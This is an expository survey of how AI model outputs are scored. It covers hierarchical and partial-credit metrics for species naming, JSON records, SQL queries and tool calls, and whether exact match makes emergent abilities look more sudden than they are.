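A single combined score can also encourage guessing. Suppose a model is sure of the genus and gives its best guess at the species probability p. Naming only the genus earns an F1 of 0.92. Naming the species earns 1 if the guess is right and 0.86 if it is wrong, so guessing the species scores better on average once p exceeds 6/13, or about 46%. A developer who tuned a model to maximise average F1 would teach it to name some species that are more likely wrong than right.

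A medical diagnosis can also be vague without being wrong. *MTDiag* (2026) tests models that question patients, and it uses codes from ICD-10, an international classification of diseases. If the reference is I21.02, a heart attack involving one particular artery, and the model answers with the broader code I21.0, the benchmark treats the answer as under-specified rather than wrong.

Closeness in a tree also doesn't make a mistake harmless. The death cap and the edible Caesar's mushroom belong to the same genus, so confusing them would score 0.86 in a tree like the treefrog's. In one of Snæbjarnarson and colleagues' examples, the picture shows Stirling Castle in Scotland and the answer given is Château de Ranrouët in France. Precision and recall are both 0.83 because the two buildings are castles, but a tourist who asked which castle it was would call the answer wrong.

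### Mean severity can improve when a model gets worse

*Making Better Mistakes* (2019) measures image classifiers by the average height, over their wrong answers, of the lowest common ancestor of the wrong answer and the correct one. Height counts levels up from the bottom of the tree, so in a tree whose branches all have the same depth, it equals the number of steps in the severity column above.

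Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021), in *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, show that a model can improve the average severity of its mistakes by making extra mild ones. If a model makes ten mistakes of severity 5, its mean severity is 5. If it then makes ten more of severity 1, the mean falls to 3, although it has made just as many serious mistakes. Karthik and colleagues found that two methods for training classifiers to use a category tree had improved the average mostly by adding mild mistakes, while the number of serious ones stayed about the same.

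Averaging over all answers, with 0 for each correct one, avoids that problem. But *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022) points out that this average favours the model that makes the fewest mistakes, so it no longer measures only how bad the mistakes are. *Hier-COS* (2025) reviews these measures and passes on the advice to report mean severity together with accuracy.

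Rayeed and colleagues' results show why. Their benchmark, Bio-VQA, tests 18 openly available models on naming the organisms in 100,000 photographs, at ranks from phylum to species. Qwen2.5-VL-3B has the lowest mean severity of the 18, at 2.22, but ranks tenth on exact match, with 35.0%. BioCLIP-2, a specialist classifier included for comparison, gets 74.3% right when told the kingdom, but has a higher mean severity of 2.52 because the few questions it gets wrong are hard ones. Choosing between the two by mean severity would therefore favor Qwen, which is right less than half as often. If the mean also includes correct answers, each with a severity of 0, BioCLIP-2's is less than half of Qwen's.

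The severity figures also leave out answers that name no category in the tree, such as "a small brown bird". These make up 17.7% of Qwen2.5-VL-3B's answers and 2.5% of BioCLIP-2's.

### Putting free text on the tree

A classifier picks a category whose place in the tree is known. A language model may instead write "I see a conifer", which software must match to a category before it can calculate any of these scores.

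Snæbjarnarson and colleagues first tested whether ordinary text similarity could replace the tree. They used two trees, the species taxonomy of iNaturalist21, a photograph collection, and one from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They drew 100,000 pairs of labels from each tree and used Kendall's τ to compare the similarity of the names with hierarchical precision. They did the same for recall, using pairs in which one label was an ancestor of the other.

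The correlations were weak. On the species tree, BERTScore had a τ of 0.01 with precision and 0.31 with recall. ROUGE, which counts shared words, did better at 0.18 and 0.41, probably because names such as "gray seal" contain the name of the broader group. A model that compared a photograph of the reference with the other label had the highest τ of any method, 0.49. Exact match, which gives nearly every pair the same score of 0, had τ values of 0.07 or less.

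Similarities inside language models also follow category trees only loosely. Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, compared 14 models' representations of nouns with the nouns' positions in WordNet, a large tree of English word meanings, and found rank correlations between 0.38 and 0.43. Neither result shows whether text similarity or tree distance is closer to human judgement.

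Since similarity could not replace the tree, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues built a procedure to place each answer on it:

1. CLIP, a model that turns text and pictures into comparable vectors, ranks all the tree's labels by similarity to the answer.
2. The software looks for a label that appears word for word in the answer, starting with the ten most similar.
3. If it finds none, it looks for labels that share a run of four, three or two words with the answer.
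4. If that also fails and the top labels have almost equal similarity, it picks a category that contains several of them.
5. Otherwise it picks the most similar label.

The researchers then placed 416 model outputs on the species tree by hand. The procedure chose the same category as they did for 47.1% of the outputs, compared with 30.3% for CLIP similarity alone and 17.5% for exact match.

The software that places answers in the tree makes mistakes, which can give a model too little credit or too much. One model answered "Strawberry poison frog" for a strawberry poison-dart frog, and the software placed the answer at "animals", so the model lost nearly all the credit. GPT-4 answered "Crane" for a blue crane, and the software placed it among pelicans, herons and ibises. Another model answered only "bird" for a Hutton's vireo, and the software placed it under "perching birds", a more specific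 group than the model had named.

The procedure's hierarchical F1 against the hand-placed categories was 0.80, so many of its misplacements were near the correct category. But the annotators only placed answers in the tree and did not rate how good they were, so this check provides no evidence that distance in the tree matches people's sense of closeness.

### Changed rankings, and figures that do not fit

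Snæbjarnarson and colleagues used the procedure to rank eight older models, including GPT-4, on 6,000 species photographs. GPT-4 came first on exact match with 14.4%, and LLaVA came last with 0.4%. On hierarchical F1, a chat version of Qwen-VL came first with 0.457, GPT-4 second with 0.451 and LLaVA third with 0.447. All eight models scored between 0.408 and 0.457. Differences this small are hard to trust when the software puts more than half of the answers in a different category from the one a person would choose.

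Some of the published figures also conflict with the definitions. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues note that precision cannot be lower than recall when every reference is at the bottom of the tree, which is true if all the branches are equally deep. Yet on the species photographs, all eight models have a precision of 0.30 to 0.36 and a recall of 0.62 to 0.69. Swapping the two columns would not change F1, but LLaVA would then have the second-lowest precision, and the paper's explanation for its high rank, that it rarely leaves the correct path, would no longer fit.

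A swap would not explain the results on the Wikidata tree. There, GPT-4 matched 78.9% of the references exactly, and an exact match has a precision of 1 if it is placed at the right category. GPT-4's average precision should be at least 0.789, but the paper reports 0.168. The most likely causes are faults in the placement procedure, the tree or the calculation, and any of them could affect the rankings.

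Bio-VQA provides a larger comparison, in which Wu-Palmer and Lin rank the models almost the same way as exact match, with rank correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 respectively. A developer who only wants to know which model names species best gains little from either score, although both can still show what kinds of mistakes a model makes.

### Uneven branches and changing names

All the depth-based scores rely on one step meaning about the same everywhere in the tree. Biologists have divided some groups much more finely than others, so this doesn't hold even in trees that experts maintain. In the taxonomy behind Bio-VQA, reptiles have had no order rank since a revision in 2022, so each reptile family is directly below its class. A wrong species in the right genus therefore gets a Wu-Palmer score of 0.80 for a reptile and 0.83 for a frog, although the mistakes are of the same kind.

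A sparse tree can also make mild mistakes impossible. *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* found that most classes in one image collection had no other class within one level. Every model had high average distances because even the nearest wrong answer was usually more than one level away.

Wikidata is also a problem because it is not a tree. A category can have several parents, and some chains of categories form loops. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues kept the longest path to each category, chose at random between paths of equal length, and removed abstract categories that created loops. Different choices would give different scores for the same answers. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues suggest that experts could give each step its own weight, which would help with uneven branches but would take a lot of work. Lin similarity bases its weights on group sizes, so those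 weights still depend on how finely people have divided each group.

Names also change. The green treefrog was *Hyla cinerea* until 2016, and a model that learned from older texts may use that name. When Rayeed and colleagues accept such synonyms, average exact match rises only from 40.0% to 41.6% overall, but by 10 points for reptiles. Many models give the class of a snake or lizard as Reptilia, which the current taxonomy has split into four. The remedy for these answers is a longer list of accepted names, as it was for SQuAD.

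### Subtracting what a guess would earn

High graded scores are easier to get on some questions than on others. *Hierarchy-Aware Supervised Uncertainty Estimation for Black-Box LLM Taxonomic Reasoning* (Xie, Lesperance and Taylor, 2026) reports a system that named the right species in 45.5% of its attempts and had an average hierarchical F1 of 0.847. Since a correct answer scores 1, its wrong answers must have averaged about 0.72. A reader who saw only the 0.847 might think the system was nearly reliable.

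Guessing can account for part of a high score. Half of Bio-VQA's photographs show chordates, so a program that always answered "Chordata" would get 50% of the phylum questions right, and three of the 18 models scored lower than that.

Chance adjustment subtracts what an uninformed answer would earn. Rayeed and colleagues apply it to another part of Bio-VQA, which asks about the colours, markings and body parts of birds. If s is the similarity between the output and the reference, and b is the average similarity of the wrong options to the reference, then

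Chance-adjusted score = (s − b)/(1 − b).

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. In their example, a bird's wing is blue and the wrong options are purple, green and yellow. A formula for how different two colours look to people gives these options similarities to blue of 0.498, 0.134 and 0.053, so b is 0.228. Purple then scores 0.35, green −0.12 and yellow −0.23. A negative score means the answer is further from the correct one than the average wrong option is.

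Rayeed and colleagues describe 0 as the chance level, but under the worked formula random guessing scores above 0 on average, because b leaves out the correct option. Someone who guesses at random among four options picks the right one a quarter of the time and scores 1. The wrong options average 0, so the guesser's expected score is 0.25. With three options it is 0.33, so guessing still earns more on questions with fewer options. Including the correct option in b would fix this. For the blue wing, b would rise to 0.42 and the score for purple would fall to 0.13.

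The same subtraction would work for a tree-based score, with b as the average score from always giving the best single answer. Rayeed and colleagues report this kind of baseline for exact match at each rank, but they do not adjust Wu-Palmer or Lin similarity this way.

### What three annotators checked

Rayeed and colleagues tested the chance-adjusted score against human judgments. Three annotators rated 306 answers to the questions about birds' colours and body parts as correct, close or far off. The answers came in equal numbers from three score bands (0 to 0.2, 0.4 to 0.6, and 0.8 to 1). The annotators agreed fairly well with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.79.

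Exact match agreed with the annotators better than the graded score did (τ_b of 0.72 versus 0.59). The average ratings help explain why. On a scale from 0 to 1, the annotators gave the top band 0.99, the middle band 0.36 and the bottom band 0.25. They saw a large gap between right and wrong answers but a small one between the two bands of wrong answers, which the graded score put much further apart, at 0.46 and 0.04.

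Exact match gives all 204 wrong answers the same score, 0. In pairs where the annotators gave some credit to one answer and none to the other, the graded score ranked the credited answer higher about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The graded score therefore gives some information about how wrong an answer is, but not much.

The score differed most from the annotators' ratings on answers that confused left and right. The score measures how near two body parts are, and a bird's left and right wings are close together in its layout. Answers that confused the two wings scored between 0.56 and 0.59, while all three annotators gave them 0. A tree has the same weakness whenever the distinction that matters most to the user is between two neighbouring categories.

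None of the 306 answers was a species name, so the test cannot show whether people's judgments agree with Wu-Palmer, Lin or hierarchical F1 scores. Rayeed and colleagues state that their human raters checked only the scoring of bird attributes. It would not be hard to test this directly by showing raters the reference and several kinds of answer, such as "barking treefrog", "amphibian" and "toad", and asking how useful each one is. Their ratings would also show whether they prefer a true but vague answer to a false but close one, which cannot be determined from a formula.

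### Answers at several levels of detail

Most factual questions have no ready-made tree, but many have correct answers at several levels of detail. In *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) give each question an ordered list of sets of correct answers, from most specific to most general. For the birthplace of the actress Fiona Lewis, the levels are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England.

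Yona and colleagues report two scores, accuracy and informativeness. Accuracy is 1 if the output matches an answer at any level. Informativeness is exp(−λ(i − 1)), where i is the most specific level that the output matches and λ sets how quickly the credit falls. An output that matches nothing gets 0 on both. With λ = ln 2, the credit for the first three levels is 1, 0.5 and 0.25, the same as in M3Exam. But Yona and colleagues put different wordings of the same answer in one set, so a date need not lose credit for its format under such a list.

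A false answer cannot score higher than a true one under this system if the matching works. A neighbouring town in Essex would score 0, and "England" would count as accurate but not very informative. The matching uses token F1 with a threshold, which has to be set carefully. If the reference levels include "1958", the wrong date "May 19, 1958" has an F1 of 0.5 with it, and a threshold below 0.5 would accept the date as correct.

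Yona and colleagues made lists of answers for 12,452 questions by giving a language model short descriptions from Wikidata. They checked 358 answers to 124 of the questions by hand and found that all were factually correct. About 6% were uninformative, such as "a music label" for a question about which music label represents a singer, and 9% were in the wrong order.

Allowing general answers made little difference to the scores of models that answered in the usual way, because these models tended to give specific answers even when wrong. The researchers therefore sampled several answers to each question and had a language model state what the answers had in common. Asked when the economist Mark Bils was born, ChatGPT gave three different days in 1958, which combine into the correct answer "1958". Combining answers this way raised accuracy under the new scoring by nearly 20 points on average.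 Scoring by semantic similarity to the single most specific reference did not show the gain.

### Knowing when to stop

Sometimes a general answer is the best one available. *RealBirdID* (2026) includes photographs that do not show enough to identify the species, and tests whether models can still name the genus. A score that compares every answer with the full species name would mark a model down for naming only the genus, even when the photograph supports nothing more specific.

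Xie and colleagues studied a system that works down the tree and stops at the first rank where it is uncertain. The system used GPT-4o to classify photographs of rare insects, spiders and their relatives. It named a class for every animal and was right 96.6% of the time, but it named a genus for only 23% of them, and 45.3% of those genus names were correct.

Xie and colleagues trained small networks to predict which of these answers were correct. They measured how often a correct answer got a higher confidence than a wrong one. When they pooled the answers from all ranks, their best design scored between 0.75 and 0.80, compared with 0.57 for a simple baseline. When they scored each rank separately and averaged the results, the gain disappeared. With Qwen3 as the helper model, the networks scored between 0.49 and 0.52, compared with 0.62 for the baseline and 0.5 for guessing.

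Pooling helps because class names are usually right and genus names often wrong, so a network can do well just by being more confident about the broader ranks. The low averages come mainly from the finer ranks, where the system gave few answers for the networks to learn from and where a user most needs to know whether to trust the name.

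## How can JSON records, database queries and tool calls earn partial credit?

Software can score a structured output by comparing it with the reference part by part, or by running it and comparing the results. The first method suits records. Two scorers published in 2026 use it, but the evidence for them comes from artificial errors and score statistics rather than people's ratings. Experts have checked both methods on database queries. Scores from running the queries match the experts' judgments much better than scores from comparing the query text, but running them still rejects many correct queries.

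JSON is a text format for records made of named fields, lists and smaller records. Comparing two JSON texts as whole strings works poorly for several reasons. The order of fields has no meaning in JSON, but swapping two fields changes the text. The order of a list may matter (the stops on a route) or not (the passengers on a bus), and the text does not show which. Values such as "NYC" and "New York" can mean the same thing. And one wrong field among fifty makes the whole record count as wrong, as one wrong slot does under joint goal accuracy.

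### One small record under five scores

In this invented example, the output misspells Alice's name and puts the city outside the customer block.

```
Reference: {"order": 17, "customer": {"name": "Alice", "city": "Leeds"}, "paid": "yes"}
Output:    {"order": 17, "customer": {"name": "Alise"}, "city": "Leeds", "paid": "yes"}
```

Field-level F1 gives a JSON record partial credit by applying slot F1 to pairs of a path and a value, such as customer/name = Alice. If the output and the reference each have four pairs and share two, precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5, while exact match gives 0.

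Tree edit distance treats each record as a tree and counts the fewest node insertions, deletions and relabellings needed to turn one tree into the other. *Structure-BiEval* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides this distance by the number of nodes in the larger tree and subtracts the result from 1. With one node for the whole record, one for each field name and one for each simple value, both trees have ten nodes. Changing Alice to Alise takes one relabelling. Moving the city takes two steps. Deleting "customer" moves its children, the name and the city, up a level, and inserting a new "customer" above the name alone puts the name back where it was. The distance is 3, so the score is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

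This calculation compares the children of a node in order. If the output had put the city last, after the payment, the distance would be 5 and the score 0.5, unless the software sorted the field names before comparing. Ignoring order is harder. Drchal (2026) notes in *Object Aligner* that finding the edit distance between unordered trees is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large case.

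Zhao and colleagues pair the tree score, which is meant to measure structure, with a content score. This second score uses path-and-value items like those in field-level F1, but divides the number of shared items by the number of distinct items across both records, which gives 2/6 here.

Object Aligner works down both records at once. For a block of named fields, its score is the weighted average of the field scores,

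Block score = Σ ωᵢvᵢ / Σ ωᵢ,

where vᵢ is how well the values of field i agree and ωᵢ is the weight someone has given that field. A missing or extra field scores 0. The table assumes equal weights and edit-distance similarity for text, so Alise scores 0.8 against Alice.

| Score | Misspelling only | Misplaced city only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Field-level F1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
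| Content score | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Normalised tree edit distance | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Object Aligner | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.60 |

F1 and the content score give the two errors the same score, because both count a value under the wrong path as wrong. The tree score differs slightly between them. Zhao and colleagues describe it as independent of the values, but that would require leaving the values out of the node labels, and a record whose only error was the misspelling would then score 1. Object Aligner barely penalizes the misspelling but penalizes the misplaced city twice, once as missing from the customer block and once as extra outside it.

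The score also depends on how the fields are weighted. For the output with both errors, tripling the weight of the order number raises Object Aligner's score from 0.60 to 0.73, and tripling the weight of the customer block lowers it to 0.53. Whoever sets the weights therefore has to know which fields matter to the people who use the records.

### Pairing the items of two lists

To give partial credit for a list, software must first pair output items with reference items. Suppose the reference has items A and B and the output has X and Y. A is 0.9 similar to X and 0.8 to Y, while B is 0.8 similar to X and 0.1 to Y. If the most similar items are paired first, A goes with X and B with Y, for an average similarity of 0.5. Pairing A with Y and B with X raises the average to 0.8. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing with the highest total similarity, and Object Aligner uses it for lists whose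 order does not matter. The list's score is that total divided by the combined number of pairs, missing items and extra items.

If order matters, the matched items must appear in the same order in both lists. Swapping two neighbouring items in a list of four then leaves three matched, one missing and one extra, for a score of 3/5. Reversing a list of four gives 1/7. Both lists would get full marks if the score ignored order.

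Identifiers need separate treatment because two correct organisation charts may number their employees differently, which makes every link such as "reports to employee 4" look wrong. Object Aligner matches the output's employee numbers to the reference's, mainly by using the other fields, and then checks the links using that mapping.

Single values can also earn partial credit. For numbers, one option is to score 1/(1 + difference), which gives 0.5 to a year that is off by one. It also gives 0.5 to an order for two items instead of one, so the schema (the description of the record's fields) should require an exact match for fields like order quantity.

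### Tests with artificial errors

Drchal tested the identifier matching on generated organisation charts. Object Aligner gave a score of 1 to all 500 perfect copies with new numbering, while a version that compared the numbers directly averaged 0.74. Drchal then damaged renumbered copies with up to eight edits each. An undamaged copy outscored a damaged one 99.6% of the time with identifier matching and 83.5% without it, counting ties as half.

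Object Aligner also served as the reward for software that repeatedly rewrites a prompt. On the generated charts with coded values and a small vocabulary, adding identifier matching to the reward raised the larger model's final score from 0.75 to 0.96 when the software also received a list of errors. On two collections of scientific abstracts, it made almost no difference. Drchal measured these gains with Object Aligner, which favours the version trained on it, but each real dataset's own score, where one existed, changed in the same direction.

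These tests show that the score falls when the record gets worse in a known way, but not whether people would consider a misplaced city worse than a misspelt name. Drchal also warns that a score of 0.51 does not mean that 51% of a record is correct.

Zhao and colleagues compared 15 models and argue that their own scores distinguish between models better than text overlap does because those scores vary more. On nested records, the variance was 0.060 for the content score and 0.015 for ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.88 on ROUGE-2 but only 0.63 on content, so text overlap probably misses errors. But variance alone is weak evidence, since random numbers would vary too.

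Partial credit may also add little when each problem has one well-defined solution. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, tested models on operations such as inserting items into a tree. They tried partial credit based on edit distance but kept 0 or 1 as the main score because it separated the models more clearly. Edit distances for trees and graphs provided additional information but applied to only a few of the tasks.

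### Running a database query instead of reading it

Text-to-SQL systems translate ordinary questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Exact match compares the text of the generated query with a reference query, so it can reject one that lists the same two conditions in the opposite order. *Exploring the Landscape of Text-to-SQL with Large Language Models* (2025) describes component match as less strict. It compares the queries clause by clause and can give partial credit.

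Execution accuracy runs the model's query and the reference query on a test database and scores 1 if the results are the same. This accepts any correct rewording, but it can accept a wrong query by luck. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) gives the example of a query that should select employees who earn more than 50,000 but omits that condition. If every relevant employee in the test database earns more than that, the results match. Two unrelated queries can also match because both return nothing.

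Zhong, Yu and Klein proposed test suites in 2020 to make such luck rarer. The software runs both queries on several versions of the database and requires the results to match on all of them. According to *Fundamental Challenges in Evaluating Text2SQL Solutions and Detecting Their Limitations* (2025), the method adds at least four carefully made variants to each database. One variant might include an employee who earns 40,000, which would expose the missing condition. If a wrong query had a 30% chance of matching on each of five databases, independently, it would pass all five only about 0.2% of the time. But a correct query that execution accuracy has already rejected would still fail, because test suites only require more matches.

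### What experts accept

Wrongful rejections are the larger problem in the best available comparison. In *ROSE*, Pei, Hou and colleagues (2026) had two experts judge the same generated queries and kept the 585 on which the experts agreed. The last two columns are calculated from the published accuracy and F1 figures.

| Score | Cohen's kappa with experts | Correct queries rejected (of 426) | Wrong queries accepted (of 159) |
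|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.01 | 422 | 0 |
| Execution accuracy | 0.26 | 255 | 3 |
| ROSE, with OpenAI's o3 | 0.80 | 39 | 9 |

The experts considered 62% of the 411 queries that execution accuracy rejected to be correct. Only three of the 174 queries it accepted were wrong. A tree comparison of the query texts did little better than exact match, with a kappa of 0.07.

The sample probably exaggerates how often execution accuracy is wrong. Only 30% of its queries passed that metric, compared with between 49% and 72% of the same systems' queries on a standard benchmark, so the sample seems to contain unusually many rejected queries. It also excludes the most debatable queries, because it keeps only the cases on which both experts agreed.

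Some rejected queries return the right information in a different column order or format. Others fit a different reasonable reading of the question, or are right where the reference is wrong. In Pei and colleagues' audit, at least one annotator flagged about 25% of the sampled references as wrong, though a separate study they cite found errors in 6.9% of the references in one benchmark.

ROSE addresses this by limiting the reference's influence. If the two results differ, a language model first judges whether the query answers the question, without seeing the reference. If it approves, a second step gives the model the reference and prompts it for reasons to overturn the verdict. If the results match, only the second step runs, to catch matches that occur by chance. ROSE still gives only 0 or 1, so its advantage comes from better verdicts rather than partial credit. Its verdicts also depend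 on the model used, and kappa fell to 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1.

The choice of score can change how systems rank. GPT-5 ranked eighth of 19 systems under execution accuracy, with 55.7%, but first under ROSE, with 88.9%. Systems trained on the benchmark's examples gained much less, probably because they had learned to write queries in the style of the benchmark's reference queries. The expert sample contained no GPT-5 queries, so it does not directly confirm GPT-5's ROSE score.

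### Partial credit for query results

*SQLMorph* (Malekpour, Riahi and colleagues, 2026) gives database queries partial credit by calculating precision, recall and F1 on the rows they return. If the reference query returns 100 rows and the model's query returns those plus 25 others, precision is 0.8, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.89. A developer can tell from the perfect recall and lower precision that the model's query is too broad.

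When queries are scored by their results, the same mistake can receive very different scores depending on the question. Leaving out a condition may add one row to a list of 100, which barely lowers the score. In a query for an average salary, the same omission produces one wrong number and a score of 0. Comparing the parts of the queries avoids this problem. *A Text-to-SQL Benchmark for Official Statistics* (2026) therefore supplements execution accuracy with F1 scores for the measures and categories that a query uses.

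Partial credit should also reflect how much work an error causes. *Both Ends Count! Just How Good are LLM Agents at "Text-to-Big SQL"?* (2026) points out that a result with the wrong number of rows always requires a new query, while a user can delete an extra column. On very large databases, though, the extra column also adds time and expense.

### Tool calls

A tool call is a request from a model to another program, such as get_restaurants with the location "New York". Under strict scoring, every call in a task must have the same function and arguments as the reference answer. *UniToolCall* (2026) reports both a strict score and a flexible score, which is the share of calls in a task that are correct. If a model gets three of four calls right, it scores 0 under the strict rule and 0.75 under the flexible one.

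Partial credit can also apply within a tool call. *From Text to Voice* (2026) requires exact matches for the function name and for numbers and other non-text values, but grades text arguments by how well they agree with the reference. This lets the wording of a message vary, but not the choice of function, since calling a similar but wrong function is usually useless.

Standardising formats before matching removes much of the apparent need for partial credit. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) compared 1,011 tool calls with the intended actions. Strict matching accepted 600 of them, or 59%. Two reviewers judged a sample of 200 calls without seeing the strict verdicts. From their judgements, Pochampally estimated that 94% or 96% of the 1,011 calls did what was intended, depending on the reviewer. A matcher that standardised spacing, numbers and calendar formats accepted 89%, and both reviewers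 approved every call in the sample that it accepted. Both reviewers came from Pochampally's lab, and Pochampally designed the matcher after seeing their verdicts, so it still needs testing on new calls.

A language-model grader can recognise equivalent values that fixed rules miss. In *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026), the grader accepts "NYC" for "New York" on the assumption that both calls would return the same restaurants. But if the restaurant database recognises only full city names, the call with "NYC" will find nothing.

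### Resemblance or effect

Running the call would show whether it is correct, but evaluators cannot always do that. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) notes that execution accuracy needs access to a database and a reference query, and that neither may be available once a system is in use. Scores based on a query's structure still need a reference query, but they don't need a database. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (2026) describes this as useful where privacy rules restrict database access.

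Measuring resemblance also helps a developer find the faulty part, but a small difference can have a large effect. *FOLBench* (Siddiqi, 2026) describes two sentence diagrams that score about 0.95 for similarity even though only one contains "not". A query missing its "not" would return exactly the people it should have excluded.

The effect of an error in a JSON record depends on the program that reads it. If a courier's software looks for the city inside the customer block, an order with the city elsewhere will fail, while a parcel addressed to "Alise" instead of "Alice" will probably arrive. Field-level F1 penalizes both errors equally. An evaluator who knows how the software works could require an exact match for the city and its position and give partial credit for the name.

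## Does exact match make model progress look more sudden than it is?

Exact match can sometimes make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, because a long answer scores nothing until the model gets nearly every part right. But some reported jumps remain under continuous scores. The dispute also mixes three separate questions: whether an ability grows smoothly, whether developers can forecast it from smaller models, and which score reflects how useful a model is. A score that works well for forecasting can still be a poor guide to usefulness.

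In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. For example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero on the arithmetic questions in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, until they reached 13 billion parameters. Their scores then improved sharply. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, and their count is a common measure of its size.) If abilities do emerge this way, a dangerous one could appear without warning.

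### Five tokens that must all be right

In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many of these jumps come from how answers are scored. A model writes its answer in tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. If an answer has L tokens and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, its expected exact-match score is p^L. Token edit distance, which counts edits in tokens instead of characters, has an expected value of about L(1 − p), so it falls linearly as p rises.

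| Chance that each token is right | Exact match on five tokens | Expected token edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.03 | 2.5 |
| 0.80 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Raising p by one percentage point adds about 0.3 points to the exact-match score when p is 0.5 and about 3.3 points when p is 0.9.

Schaeffer and colleagues relate p to model size through the model's loss, the average of −log p over the tokens. They assume that loss falls as a power of the number of parameters, roughly as researchers have observed. Suppose the loss is 1.6 for a small model and halves with every tenfold increase in size. Over five sizes, p then rises from 0.20 to 0.45, 0.67, 0.82 and 0.90. Exact match on a five-token answer goes from 0.0003 to 0.02, 0.14, 0.37 and 0.61, so it stays near zero for the first two sizes and then climbs quickly.

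Small tests and gaps between model sizes make the rise look even sharper. A model with a true score of 0.02 has a 13% chance of getting all 100 questions wrong on a 100-question test. The four GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could query had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters, with a 26-fold gap between the last two, where the score rises most.

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) cites well-known results from Ganguli and colleagues on three-digit addition. Accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion parameters, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. If every answer had three digits and errors were independent, the formula would give per-digit accuracy as the cube root of these figures: 22%, 43% and 93%. These values rise fairly steadily with the logarithm of model size. The calculation is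 rough, because some sums have four digits and one token can contain several digits. Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledge that errors are not independent.

### Arithmetic, BIG-Bench and jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation by having GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Under exact match, performance jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same outputs by token edit distance, performance improved smoothly. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest models scored above chance under exact match. Scores fell as answers got longer, roughly as the formula predicts.

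Berti and colleagues object that the plot of this last result has a logarithmic accuracy axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to almost 100% look gentle. They consider such a rise a significant jump. This is partly a disagreement about words, since the formula predicts a steep rise for long answers. The formula is meant to show that a steep rise in the score doesn't require an equally sudden change in the model.

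The BIG-Bench survey found that at most five of the 39 scores preferred by BIG-Bench tasks showed any possible jump. In a hand-labelled list of jumps from a project Wei co-authored, more than 92% occurred under exact match or multiple-choice grade, which gives 1 if the model's most probable option is the correct one. The 92% is weaker evidence if many tasks use those two scores, because the most common scores would produce the most jumps anyway.

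The count of five also depends on a cut-off. It is based on an "emergence score", which divides the gap between the best and worst results by the typical change from one model size to the next. According to Berti and colleagues, the survey counted only emergence scores above 100. They point out that four models with results of 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get just 8.5, although most people would call the last step a jump.

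Schaeffer and colleagues also rescored Google's LaMDA models on the same tasks, and the jumps disappeared when they replaced multiple-choice grade with the Brier score. The Brier score is the squared difference between the probabilities a model gives and the correct ones (1 for the right option and 0 for the others).

The researchers also produced jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. In models that compressed and rebuilt small photographs, the average error fell smoothly as the models grew. When the researchers instead counted only the photographs whose error was below a fixed cut-off, the curve jumped. Models that classified handwritten characters improved gradually when scored on single characters, but abruptly when they had to get several right at once. These experiments prove that a score can create a jump, but not that it created any particular jump in a language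 model.

The paper states that large language models may still have emergent abilities. Schaeffer was less cautious when speaking to Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric".

### Jumps that remain under finer scores

Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact match on long answers could make gradual gains look like emergence. They called this at best an incomplete explanation of emergence, partly because three tasks that require written answers also showed jumps under every other score BIG-Bench provides for them. Those scores include BLEU and ROUGE, which measure word overlap, and BLEURT, a trained similarity score.

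The evidence from BLEU is weaker than it looks. Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU and one version of ROUGE also rise nonlinearly as per-word accuracy improves. BLEU takes the geometric mean of the shares of matching sequences of one, two, three and four words. If each word is right with probability p, those shares are about p, p², p³ and p⁴, and their geometric mean is about p^2.5. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 then lifts BLEU from about 0.18 to 0.77, so partial credit doesn't guarantee a smooth curve. Schaeffer and colleagues don't make this argument about BLEURT.

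A smooth metric can also make progress look more gradual than it is. On all six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss on the correct answer fell even among small models that scored no better than chance, which suggests progress that the scores missed. But on the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong options fell too, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. The losses on right and wrong options diverged only at about the model size where accuracy began to rise sharply, so the earlier decline on these tasks did not mean the models were getting better at choosing.

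Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found the same pattern using a different measure of progress, training loss. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and compared performance on 12 test sets with training loss, regardless of model size. On eight sets, performance improved from the start. On the other four (two exam collections and two versions of a set of school mathematics problems), it stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then climbed.

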